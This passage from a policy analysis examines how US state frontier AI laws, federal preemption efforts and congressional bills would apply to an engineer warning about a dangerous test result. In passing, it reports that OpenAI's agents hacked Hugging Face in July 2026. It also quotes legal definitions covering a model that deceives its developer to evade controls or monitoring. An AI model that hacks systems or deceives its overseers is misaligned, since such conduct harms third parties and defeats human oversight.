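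New York's law gives officials the most room to add requirements. The new office can write rules and may consider requiring more reports from developers. It could perhaps require them to report alarming test results as well as incidents, without waiting for the legislature.

### Why the Hugging Face hack didn't count

A critical safety incident, under all three laws, is one of four events:

- someone steals, alters or gets into a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury
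- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and not during a test designed to provoke such behavior.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of a few things, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

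The engineer's test result is not an incident under this definition, because the model hasn't hurt anyone or deceived its developer. Even if it did count, California's 15-day deadline would let the company release the model before reporting the result.

The definition also excluded the July 2026 hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The hack is not known to have injured anyone, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion.

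The states have one way to broaden reporting without changing their definitions. They can designate a federal law, rule or guidance document with incident-reporting standards at least as strict as their own, and let companies follow it instead. A company that chooses this option violates state law if it falls short of the federal standard, so a state could make voluntary federal guidance binding on the companies that opt in. The guidance that federal agencies published in October covers near-misses, which the state laws mostly leave out, but a state would have to decide whether the guidance is strict enough overall.

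### The engineer's letter under SB 53

SB 53's whistleblower section protects a "covered employee", meaning an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who tests whether the company's models could help someone make biological weapons almost certainly qualifies, but one who trains models and happened to see the test results in a shared folder probably doesn't. The section mentions only employees, so an outside contractor who ran the test would have trouble claiming its protection.

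A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the report is true, but doesn't have to be right. The danger standard is demanding. Sayidali and colleagues compare it unfavorably with the leading whistleblower bill in Congress, which would protect reports of substantial and specific dangers that fall short of a catastrophe.

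The engineer would probably do better to report a violation, because that wouldn't require showing that the model could kill more than 50 people. Suppose the company's published framework promises that managers will see every result on biological weapons before they approve a release. Leaving a result out of the safety file would then arguably breach the framework, and the law prohibits a large developer from breaching its own framework.

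Reporting a violation also solves some of the engineer's other legal problems. SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower statute in place, so employees outside the covered group can use that statute to report SB 53 violations. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets should also apply, since it covers reports to state as well as federal officials.

All this depends on what the company has promised. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A vague framework would therefore be hard to breach. The transparency report might give the engineer a second violation to disclose, because a summary that leaves out the worst result could well be misleading, but the company doesn't have to publish the report until the day of the release.

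The law protects reports that a covered employee makes to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The attorney general's whistleblower hotline takes these reports. The section doesn't define "federal authority", but the term would presumably include the FTC and perhaps the federal testing center.

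The Office of Emergency Services is not on the list, although it runs the state's reporting portal. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the office's web page on the law, invites members of the public to report critical safety incidents there in confidence. An engineer could easily find the portal before the hotline. If the engineer then used it to report a danger and no violation, SB 53 might offer no protection. (Illinois avoided this problem by adding its emergency agency to the list.)

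California's Office of Emergency Services collects incident reports. It must review those from developers and may review those from the public, but it can't fine a company. The attorney general receives employees' warnings and is the only official who can sue for a fine. Either office can pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency. SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law, an exemption that protects the engineer's identity and the company's secrets.

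Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share reports quarterly with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. This may work well for a slow problem, but the engineer has ten days, and the model could come out before the first update.

If the company retaliates, the employee can sue. Once the employee shows that the report was probably a contributing factor, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. A judge can grant a temporary order while the case continues and award lawyers' fees to an employee who wins.

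Other states' general whistleblower laws are better for an engineer who can't name a violation. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but Sayidali and colleagues identify New York as an exception to the states that protect only reports of illegal conduct. Illinois appears to be another, since its general Whistleblower Act covers any employee who reports in good faith a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. An engineer in Chicago or New York may therefore be freer to report a danger that breaks no law than one in San Francisco, where far more of the industry's safety staff work.

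### Whether a state can halt a release

None of the three laws lets an official halt a release because a model is dangerous. New York and Illinois come closest, by barring a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement only has to identify the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts, and doesn't cover the model's safety. The fine for failing to file it is $1,000 a day.

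The larger fines are unlikely to deter a frontier developer either, because $1 million is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for even the smallest company that could be fined that much. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the first version of the RAISE Act set much higher maximums of $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones.

An attorney general may be able to get a court order under a different law. California's Unfair Competition Law, for instance, lets the attorney general ask a judge to stop a business practice that violates another statute, and SB 53 leaves a company's duties under other laws intact. In principle, a judge could order the engineer's company to follow its own framework before releasing the model. To get that order within ten days, the state's lawyers would need strong evidence and a judge willing to intervene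 in a dispute about safety testing. As with a congressional hearing, threatening to bring the case might be more useful than bringing it.

### Whether California settled for too little

Critics argue that California gave up too much to get the law passed. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed who was eligible and weakened the safeguards critics wanted. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) said that the law was weakened after the tech industry lobbied. A California Legislature analysis dates the Assembly's amendments to September 5, 2025, less than four weeks before Newsom signed the bill.

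Before writing this law, state senator Scott Wiener wrote a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. After the Hugging Face hack, Wiener said that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake, according to Pho.

Defenders of SB 53 say critics judge it by the wrong standard. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the law as a way to gather evidence. Regulating AI too early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. To address both risks, California lets companies design their own ways of managing risk, requires them to disclose what they do, and gives government bodies ways to check it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives a similar account. Some conservatives agree, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency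 the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

This is a good argument against writing technical standards into a statute, but a much weaker one for protecting only some employees. If companies run the tests and summarize the results themselves, their employees are among the few people who can tell whether they did so honestly. A "trust but verify" law depends on those employees more than an ordinary safety law does, so the critics' point about whistleblowers is strongest if the defenders are right about the law's purpose.

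The Hugging Face case raises the same difficulty, because a law meant to gather evidence about AI risks did not require a report on one of the most important AI incidents of its first year. Singer and colleagues accept that California will have to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also treat how to sort incident reports as a choice the state still has to get right.

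There is little evidence so far on how the law works in practice. The National Law Review notes that the Office of Emergency Services will begin publishing anonymized incident summaries by January 1, 2027, and that the attorney general will begin reporting on whistleblower disclosures. Until then, people outside the state government can't tell how many warnings, if any, it has received from employees. The reports will contain only aggregated information, so they may not show what officials did with any particular warning.

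### What attorneys general can do without an AI law

State attorneys general can act against a developer without a frontier AI law. Every state has a consumer protection law, usually similar to the federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices, that generally lets the attorney general demand documents and sue.

Florida, which is not one of the three states with a frontier law, sued OpenAI in June 2026. Eight more attorneys general sued the company on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide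 policies.

The frontier laws would do little about harms like these. A chatbot that contributed to 60 suicides over several years would not meet the definition of a catastrophic risk, because the deaths would not come from a single incident. An insider with proof that a company had hidden such harms would therefore want an attorney general to use ordinary consumer law.

California's own case is closer to the engineer's. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August 2026. He served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued the company on November 15. The suit accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards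 and monitoring, according to the department's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026).

These are allegations, and OpenAI may defeat them. But Bonta's theory is important because it concerns what a developer does inside the company before a model reaches customers, the same kind of conduct the engineer's letter describes. The suit also shows that the attorney general can sue over an incident that falls below SB 53's reporting threshold.

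California also went from a formal investigation to a lawsuit in about three months, which is fairly quick for litigation but still far too slow for the engineer. The FTC had opened its inquiry earlier and was still demanding testimony in late October.

### Political backing in the states

State officials have supported regulating frontier developers more openly than the White House has. When Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, he said that many in Washington were "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation", as Capitol News Illinois reported. The bill had broad bipartisan support in the legislature, according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. The lawsuits also come from officials of both parties, since Florida's attorney general is a Republican and California's is a Democrat.

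Voters in all four of these states elect their attorneys general, many of whom hope to run for higher office. Suing an unpopular company on behalf of children appeals to voters almost anywhere. A danger that the public can't see in an unreleased model is harder to campaign on, and an attorney general who delays a popular product over a disputed test could look foolish. Attorneys general therefore probably have a stronger electoral incentive to act on a warning about harm that has already happened.

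California's officials are under particular pressure because most leading developers have their headquarters there. These companies employ many highly paid people, and the state budget relies heavily on taxes from high earners, including taxes on their gains from shares. Anthropic's share sale alone could bring in a lot of revenue. The industry's influence probably helps explain why SB 1047 failed. Pho recalls that eight California members of Congress took the unusual step of intervening over the bill before Newsom vetoed it.

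This pressure falls more heavily on the governor than on the attorney general, who has no budget to balance. This matters because the governor controls the Office of Emergency Services, while voters elect the attorney general separately. Bonta has now sued one of the state's most valuable companies. In September he said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, as Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta*.

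Developers can't avoid much of this regulation by moving. New York's law covers any frontier model that operates even partly in the state, wherever the company has its headquarters. The industry may not be very worried by the new statutes. Fisher Phillips notes that OpenAI and Anthropic approved of the Illinois bill, perhaps because they already did most of what it required, or because they preferred similar state laws to 50 different ones.

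### Lawyers but few testers

Attorneys general have experienced litigators and can share the cost of a large case by suing together, but they don't have the staff to test an unreleased model themselves. None of the three laws creates a state laboratory like the federal testing center, so officials would need outside experts to judge the engineer's result, as congressional committees would. They wouldn't need those experts if the engineer reported a broken promise, because a lawyer can compare a framework with a safety file.

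New York and Illinois have arranged to pay for some expertise by charging large developers for the cost of administering the laws, so the offices' budgets can grow without competing with schools and roads for state money. SB 53 has no such charge, so the Office of Emergency Services must fund its AI work some other way. The office also spends much of its time on wildfires and earthquakes, although it runs the reporting portal through its cybersecurity center.

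California has begun to hire people who know the subject. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report, now works at the Office of Emergency Services. But Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who also co-wrote it, has gone to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, has gone to OpenAI. Any state that wants to judge an engineer's warning will have to compete for staff with the companies it oversees, which can pay far more.

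The states' main advantage is their independence from the president, who can't fire California Attorney General Rob Bonta or appoint his successor. An administration that wanted to protect a developer from a state case would have to override the law behind it, which would probably be harder with an ordinary consumer protection law than with a new statute about frontier AI.

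## Whether the executive branch can override state AI laws by itself

The president cannot cancel a state AI law by executive order. As of early December 2026, the executive branch does not appear to have displaced any of the laws that give state officials power over frontier developers, although the pessimist's fourth premise is that federal action is displacing them. But the executive branch can make a state law risky or expensive to enforce. In Colorado, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit that stopped the state from enforcing its main AI law before any judge had ruled on its validity.

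### What it takes to displace a state law

Courts recognize three ways in which federal law can preempt state law:

- **Express preemption:** Congress writes the displacement into a statute. The 1978 law that deregulated airlines, for example, forbids states to regulate air fares and routes.
- **Conflict preemption:** A company can't obey both laws, or the state law obstructs a federal goal. In 2000 the Supreme Court blocked a state-law suit against Honda over a car without an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint.
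- **Field preemption:** Federal regulation is so thorough that it leaves the states no room. States can't set their own radiation safety standards for nuclear power plants, for example.

All three normally require a statute, or a regulation that an agency issued under authority from Congress. An executive order not based on a statute only instructs federal officials. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court applied this limit to a memorandum in which President George W. Bush told state courts to reconsider the cases of certain Mexican prisoners. Texas refused, and the Court held that Bush could not make a state set aside its own law without authority from Congress. Courts have let some presidential agreements with foreign governments override state law, but the September accord is an agreement with companies.

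President Trump seems to accept that he can't override state AI laws by himself. In his order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), he wrote that his administration "must act with the Congress" to get a single national standard, and he told his advisers to draft the legislation. JD Supra's *Navigating the Emerging Federal-State AI Showdown* points out that state AI laws stay in effect until someone defeats them in court or Congress preempts them.

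Trump's deregulation has also made preemption harder to argue. In the December order, he told the Justice Department to claim, among other things, that existing federal regulations preempt state AI laws. But almost no federal regulations cover frontier models, partly because Trump revoked Biden's order before the Commerce Department finished its reporting rule. If that rule existed, the government's lawyers could at least look for a conflict between it and California's SB 53.

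The lawyers might argue instead that the federal government has chosen to leave AI companies alone and that states must respect that choice. Oil companies made a similar argument in the 1980s, saying Puerto Rico could not regulate gasoline prices because Congress had let federal controls lapse. The Supreme Court rejected it in *Puerto Rico Department of Consumer Affairs v. Isla Petroleum* (1988) because no federal law still in force required a free market.

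### The interstate commerce claim

The Justice Department can also argue that a state law violates the Constitution directly, which doesn't require a conflicting federal law. One such claim rests on the clause that gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Courts have long held that the clause also limits the states, even where Congress hasn't legislated. Trump complained in the December order that state AI laws sometimes "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders".

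*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made this claim harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of breeding pigs kept in very small pens. Californians buy almost all their pork from other states, so most of the farmers who had to change their methods were outside California. All nine justices still rejected a rule against state laws with large practical effects elsewhere.

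The producers also argued that the burden on commerce clearly outweighed any benefit to Californians. They lost that argument 5–4, and the five justices disagreed about why. Some thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty, while others thought the producers hadn't shown a large enough burden on interstate commerce. Most of the justices would still let judges weigh burdens against benefits in some cases, so challengers to other state laws can still make this argument.

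The frontier AI laws look easier to defend than the pork law. They don't favor local companies, and California's law mostly affects companies based in California. The burden is largely paperwork, and preventing mass deaths is a more conventional reason for a state to legislate than protecting pigs in other states. The three states set different deadlines for reporting incidents, but a company can meet all of them by meeting the shortest.

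Illinois may be the most exposed of the three. *Ross* left in place older rulings against states that directly regulate conduct wholly outside their borders. Illinois's SB 315 requires a large developer to send officials summaries of the risks from models that it uses only inside the company, perhaps only in San Francisco. New York's RAISE Act covers only models with some connection to the state, so it should be safer from this objection.

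### The free-speech claim

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In the December order, Trump asked the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may force AI companies to disclose information unconstitutionally. This part of the order is the most relevant to SB 53, because the law mostly requires publishing and reporting.

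Courts usually let governments require companies to give customers plain facts about a product, such as its ingredients. They are much more suspicious of requirements to state an opinion on a controversial subject. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, sided with X in its challenge to a state law requiring social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. A developer challenging SB 53 could argue that catastrophic AI risk is just as controversial, and that the state is forcing it into a debate about whether its product might kill people.

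California could reply that a test result is a fact, and that companies routinely report dangerous defects in cars and drugs. This argument is fairly convincing for test results, but less so for a company's judgment about how likely a catastrophe is.

xAI has already tried a related argument against another California law, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. A judge refused to block that law, and xAI's appeal was before the Ninth Circuit when Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* described the case. The appeal may tell developers a good deal about their chances against SB 53.

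The effect on the engineer would depend on which parts of SB 53 a court struck down. The whistleblower section could well survive, because it doesn't force a company to publish anything. But the engineer's best argument is that the company broke its own published safety framework, and a company that no longer had to publish one could withdraw it. The engineer would then have to report a danger instead, and SB 53 protects such a report only if the danger is potentially catastrophic.

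### What Trump ordered in December 2025

The AI news site Transformer posted a leaked early draft of the order on November 19, 2025 (Broadband Breakfast, 2025). The draft criticized California's frontier law, but Trump named only Colorado's in the version he signed. The White House may have thought Colorado's law, which is about discrimination, was an easier target than California's, which is about catastrophes. Leaving California's law out doesn't protect it, because Trump told officials to look for other "onerous" laws and did not exempt frontier safety.

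He gave officials five ways to put pressure on the states, and by early December 2026 they had made uneven progress.

The Justice Department created an AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026, a day before its deadline. Its "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with Trump's policy of minimal regulation. The department has supported xAI against Colorado and Minnesota. In November it set up a separate task force to coordinate the department's civil and criminal cases involving AI and act as its main link to the SI Force, according to Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

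The Commerce Department had until March 11 to publish a list of onerous state laws, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted in April. It is unclear whether Commerce has published one. The list matters because Trump tied other parts of the order to it.

In one of those parts, Trump told Commerce to deny leftover funds from a rural internet program to any state with a law on the list, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law." About $21 billion was at stake. The agency in charge missed its March 11 deadline for guidance because it wanted more time to review comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). In June its head promised guidance "this summer", according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). The agency issued a new policy notice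 by early September, but states would have to wait for the rest of the guidance, according to Neenan's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (2026). Keith's *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (2026) reported that they were still waiting on September 30.

Trump also asked every agency to consider attaching conditions to its discretionary grants. A state that already had an AI law could get the money by signing a binding agreement not to enforce it during the grant. SB 53 would then remain law but be useless to the engineer. However, courts generally require Congress to authorize grant conditions and make them clear, and Congress never attached an AI condition to most of these programs. A separately elected attorney general might also not feel bound by an agreement the governor signed.

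The FTC (2026) published its part of the plan as a proposal in July, almost four months late. The commission argues that a company deceives its customers if it secretly distorts an AI system's answers for ideological reasons. It says a state law that forces companies to do this would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal law. The digital rights group EFF (2026) replied that the FTC can't preempt state AI laws that Congress has left in place. Comments closed on July 31, and it is unclear whether the FTC has adopted a final version. Even a final statement would only set out the agency's view of the law, which judges could reject. It would also have little bearing on SB 53, which doesn't tell companies what answers their models should give.

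The assignment that could affect frontier laws most went to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcast companies. Trump told its chair, Brendan Carr, to begin considering a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Carr said the next day that the FCC would do so (Roy, 2025, *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says*). But his 90-day deadline starts only when Commerce publishes its list, and it is unclear whether the FCC has opened a proceeding.

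An FCC regulation could preempt SB 53's reporting rules without a new statute if it is valid, which depends largely on whether Congress gave the FCC power over AI models. The commission seemed unsure in 2025, when it asked the public in an earlier inquiry to "provide legal theories" for preempting state AI rules under telecommunications law, according to HWG's *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert* (2025). Twenty-three attorneys general answered that none of the state AI laws they described was "remotely related" to running a telecommunications network, as quoted in Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down*. The privacy group EPIC (2026) also argued that Congress had given the FCC no such power.

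The states seem to have the better argument. The FCC can't write banking law just because banks use the internet, and the same reasoning would apply to chatbots. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), a federal appeals court also refused to let the FCC block all state net neutrality rules after the FCC had given up its own authority to regulate in that area.

### The fight over Colorado's law

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, required companies to take reasonable care that high-risk AI systems did not discriminate against protected groups. It would have taken effect on June 30, 2026. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on April 9, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. The company claimed that the law violated its freedom of speech, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and denied equal protection.

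The Justice Department joined the case on April 24. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) said this appears to be the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since Trump's order. The government argued that the law violated equal protection by pushing companies to adjust their systems' results by race and sex. It also objected to an exemption for systems meant to increase diversity or make up for past discrimination, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*.

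Three days later, with Colorado's agreement, a magistrate judge stopped the state from enforcing the law. The state may not even open an investigation until 14 days after the court rules on a motion that xAI hasn't filed yet. xAI doesn't have to file it until 28 days after Colorado finishes writing rules under the law. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session, and it permanently protects companies from enforcement over violations that occur while it is in effect. Jenner & Block says Weiser agreed not to enforce the law against xAI, but the text of the order isn't limited to one company.

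On May 14, Colorado repealed the law and replaced it with SB 26-189, which companies must follow from January 1, 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). As of mid-November, no judge had ruled on whether either version was constitutional. Unless the court lifts the freeze, Weiser could be unable to investigate violations of the new law when it takes effect.

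An employee who warned Weiser about a violation would therefore have reached an official who had given up the power to act on it. For that employee, the result would be much the same as if a court had found that federal law displaced Colorado's, though no court did.

The federal government might find it harder to join a case against California's SB 53. It joined the Colorado case under the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which gives it a right to join equal protection cases that the attorney general certifies as important. SB 53 is about catastrophic risk and raises no obvious equal protection claim. Without one, the government would have to ask a judge for permission to join a company's case or bring its own, and it might struggle to show that it can sue over a company's free-speech rights.

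### Whether anyone has challenged the frontier laws

Nobody appears to have challenged SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 in court as of early December 2026. The largest developers may see little point in suing. OpenAI and Anthropic approved of the Illinois bill, and a company preparing to sell shares would probably not want to explain a lawsuit to avoid publishing its safety plans. xAI is a more likely challenger, since it brought the Colorado, Minnesota and training-data cases.

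A company that wants to block the New York and Illinois laws before they take effect on January 1 may already have waited too long. xAI sued Minnesota on July 27 over a ban, effective August 1, on AI tools that create fake nude images. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI, according to *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). On September 4, the judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after it passed to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge also found no irreparable harm and said the public interest favored the state, but did not discuss whether the law was constitutional. xAI has appealed.

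New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act in March, and Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July. A company that waited until December to sue over either law would have to explain a longer delay than xAI's, though another judge might be more willing to excuse it.

The administration's own policy has also made a challenge awkward. The Justice Department could still argue that safety rules should be national and voluntary, but it would have a harder time calling states absurd for seeking some of the same precautions as the September accord.

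### Whether the threat alone has worked

Fear of a lawsuit or a loss of funds can lead state officials to delay, narrow or decline to enforce a law that no court has struck down. Colorado is the best evidence that this has happened with AI, though the federal threat was only one cause there. Colorado's governor had doubts about the law when he signed it in 2024, and legislators postponed it in August 2025, four months before Trump's order. Weiser also had a good reason to accept a freeze in April 2026, since he would otherwise have been defending a law that the legislature was about to rewrite.

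A clearer example of federal money influencing state legislation comes from outside AI. *Trump admin demands states exempt ISPs from net neutrality and price laws* (Brodkin, 2025) reports that a California legislator dropped a bill on broadband prices because it threatened the state's share of the same rural internet program. The Trump administration had interpreted the program's rules as forbidding states to regulate prices. The bill hadn't yet passed, so the legislator could drop it without having to get a law repealed.

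California later proved harder to deter. Neenan (2026) reported in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* that the state accepted money from the program in November 2026 while insisting that it still wanted to enforce its net neutrality rules. That dispute wasn't about AI, but it suggests that a state may take the money and contest the conditions afterwards.

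Most of the AI evidence also suggests that states have not been widely deterred. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026) reports that six months after Trump's order, states had introduced more AI bills than in the previous year, including some from Republicans. Mary Edly-Allen, the Illinois senator who sponsored SB 315, dismissed the threat, saying "we're pretty independent". On December 1 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, described state AI regulation as still expanding (Jones, 2026, *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year*). After eight states sued OpenAI in October, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, saw attorneys general as newly willing to act quickly against AI developers.

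These examples come from officials who went ahead. If an official set aside an insider's letter to avoid a fight with Washington, there would be no public record of it. New York lowered the RAISE Act's maximum fines between the version its legislature passed in 2025 and the final one, and Trump signed his order during that time. But industry lobbying and the wish to match California's law could explain the lower fines without the order.

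For the engineer, deterrence is most likely to matter in a state with a small budget and an attorney general who has never fought the administration. It is least likely to matter in California, where Attorney General Rob Bonta has opposed preemption "on any front" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025). Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 despite Trump's order.

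### The case for one national rule

Trump's main argument in the December order was that 50 different sets of rules make compliance difficult, especially for start-ups, while American companies are competing with foreign rivals. The argument is reasonable for laws on hiring, lending or chatbots, which small companies in every state might have to follow. It is weaker for the three frontier laws, which closely resemble one another and exempt start-ups from most requirements.

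There is a better argument for national rules on frontier models. A model that helps someone make a pathogen endangers people in every state, including states that had no say in California's SB 53. The federal government also has classified intelligence and experienced testers that state officials lack. Because most of the leading developers are in California, a bad rule there would affect the rest of the country.

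Many state officials accept at least part of this. Twenty-six attorneys general from both parties urged Congress in September 2026 to create a comprehensive framework for AI immediately (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans*, 2026). They disagree with the White House mostly about what should happen before Congress acts and whether states may set stricter rules once it does.

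The states have the stronger case on the first point. If a court struck down SB 53 now, no federal safety file requirement would replace it, and the engineer would have one fewer violation to report. The second point depends on what a federal statute would require of developers and which state laws its savings clause would preserve.

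## Bills in Congress to override state laws or create a federal regulator

Congress could displace all three state frontier laws with one statute. The president can't do that by executive order, and judges could do it only case by case. The pessimist's fourth premise, that federal action is displacing the state laws, therefore depends mostly on Congress. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law that preempts state rules on frontier AI.

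Congress could also reduce the engineer's need for a state official by giving a federal agency the power to demand the missing test result and hold back the model. Several bills from 2026 would have created new federal powers but also overridden state laws, so they would have helped the engineer in some ways and hurt in others.

### Two failed attempts in 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years and offered no federal safety rules in their place. In the Senate, Republican Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on broadband money, partly because Senate rules bar provisions that don't affect the budget from such bills. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect state laws on children and musicians, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version and then withdrew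 her support. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

The vote makes opposition to preemption look stronger than it was, because Cruz and other senators who would have accepted some version of the moratorium voted to remove it once the deal had collapsed. Still, removing it had a large practical effect. Less than three months later, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's frontier AI law, which the House version would have barred the state from enforcing until 2035.

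House Republican leaders tried again that autumn. They wanted to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes, and Trump publicly supported the idea. Members of both parties objected, and the leaders gave up in early December. Days later Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws.

### The Great American AI Act

The next attempt combined federal rules with preemption of state laws. On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and two more House members from each party released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, Mollenkamp reported for Roll Call.

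Many of the federal duties resembled those in the state laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish a safety framework, publish a report before deploying each new frontier model, and report accidents to the federal testing center. Zweifel-Keegan noted that the fines of $1 million to $3 million also matched those in state law.

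The draft would have given the testing center a statutory basis for the first time, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. It also provided for independent verification organizations, outside bodies that check whether a developer is managing catastrophic risks adequately. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) adds that the draft included whistleblower protections taken from an earlier bipartisan bill.

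Trahan's office said that the state frontier laws would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the rules. This would have been much better for the engineer than the 2025 moratorium, because the company's duties would have continued under federal law.

The draft drew objections from people who wanted more regulation and people who wanted less. One critic argued in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft would turn the minimum standard set by states into a national maximum. If the federal rules proved too weak, states would have had to wait three years to add to them. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter".

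The White House was skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Less than three months earlier, the White House had told Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". Zweifel-Keegan thought the draft bill fit better with Trump's more recent interest in overseeing new models.

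The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, used the June shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 to argue for legislation. It wrote that even if the shutdown was justified, the government had been caught by surprise and had used improvised, possibly unlawful powers without giving the company due process. The same argument applies to an insider's warning, because an official with a clear power to hold back a model, and a set procedure for using it, is more likely to act on an engineer's letter than one who has to rely on a strained reading of an export law.

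### What the July bill offered

On July 23, seven weeks after releasing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its frontier safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls that fast for Congress on any subject. Trahan has since revised the bill, but the July text remains the most detailed example of what Congress might offer in exchange for preemption.

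The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary order a company to suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defined a catastrophic risk much as the state laws do, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage.

The secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, without a finished technical assessment. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip this step if the danger was too imminent. The order would take effect as soon as the company received it and last up to 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing, but courts ordinarily could not review the order until the secretary made it final. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and deliberate ones could lead to ten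 years in prison.

This power would be more useful in the engineer's ten days than any that federal or state officials have now, because a commerce secretary who believed the letter could stop the release the same day.

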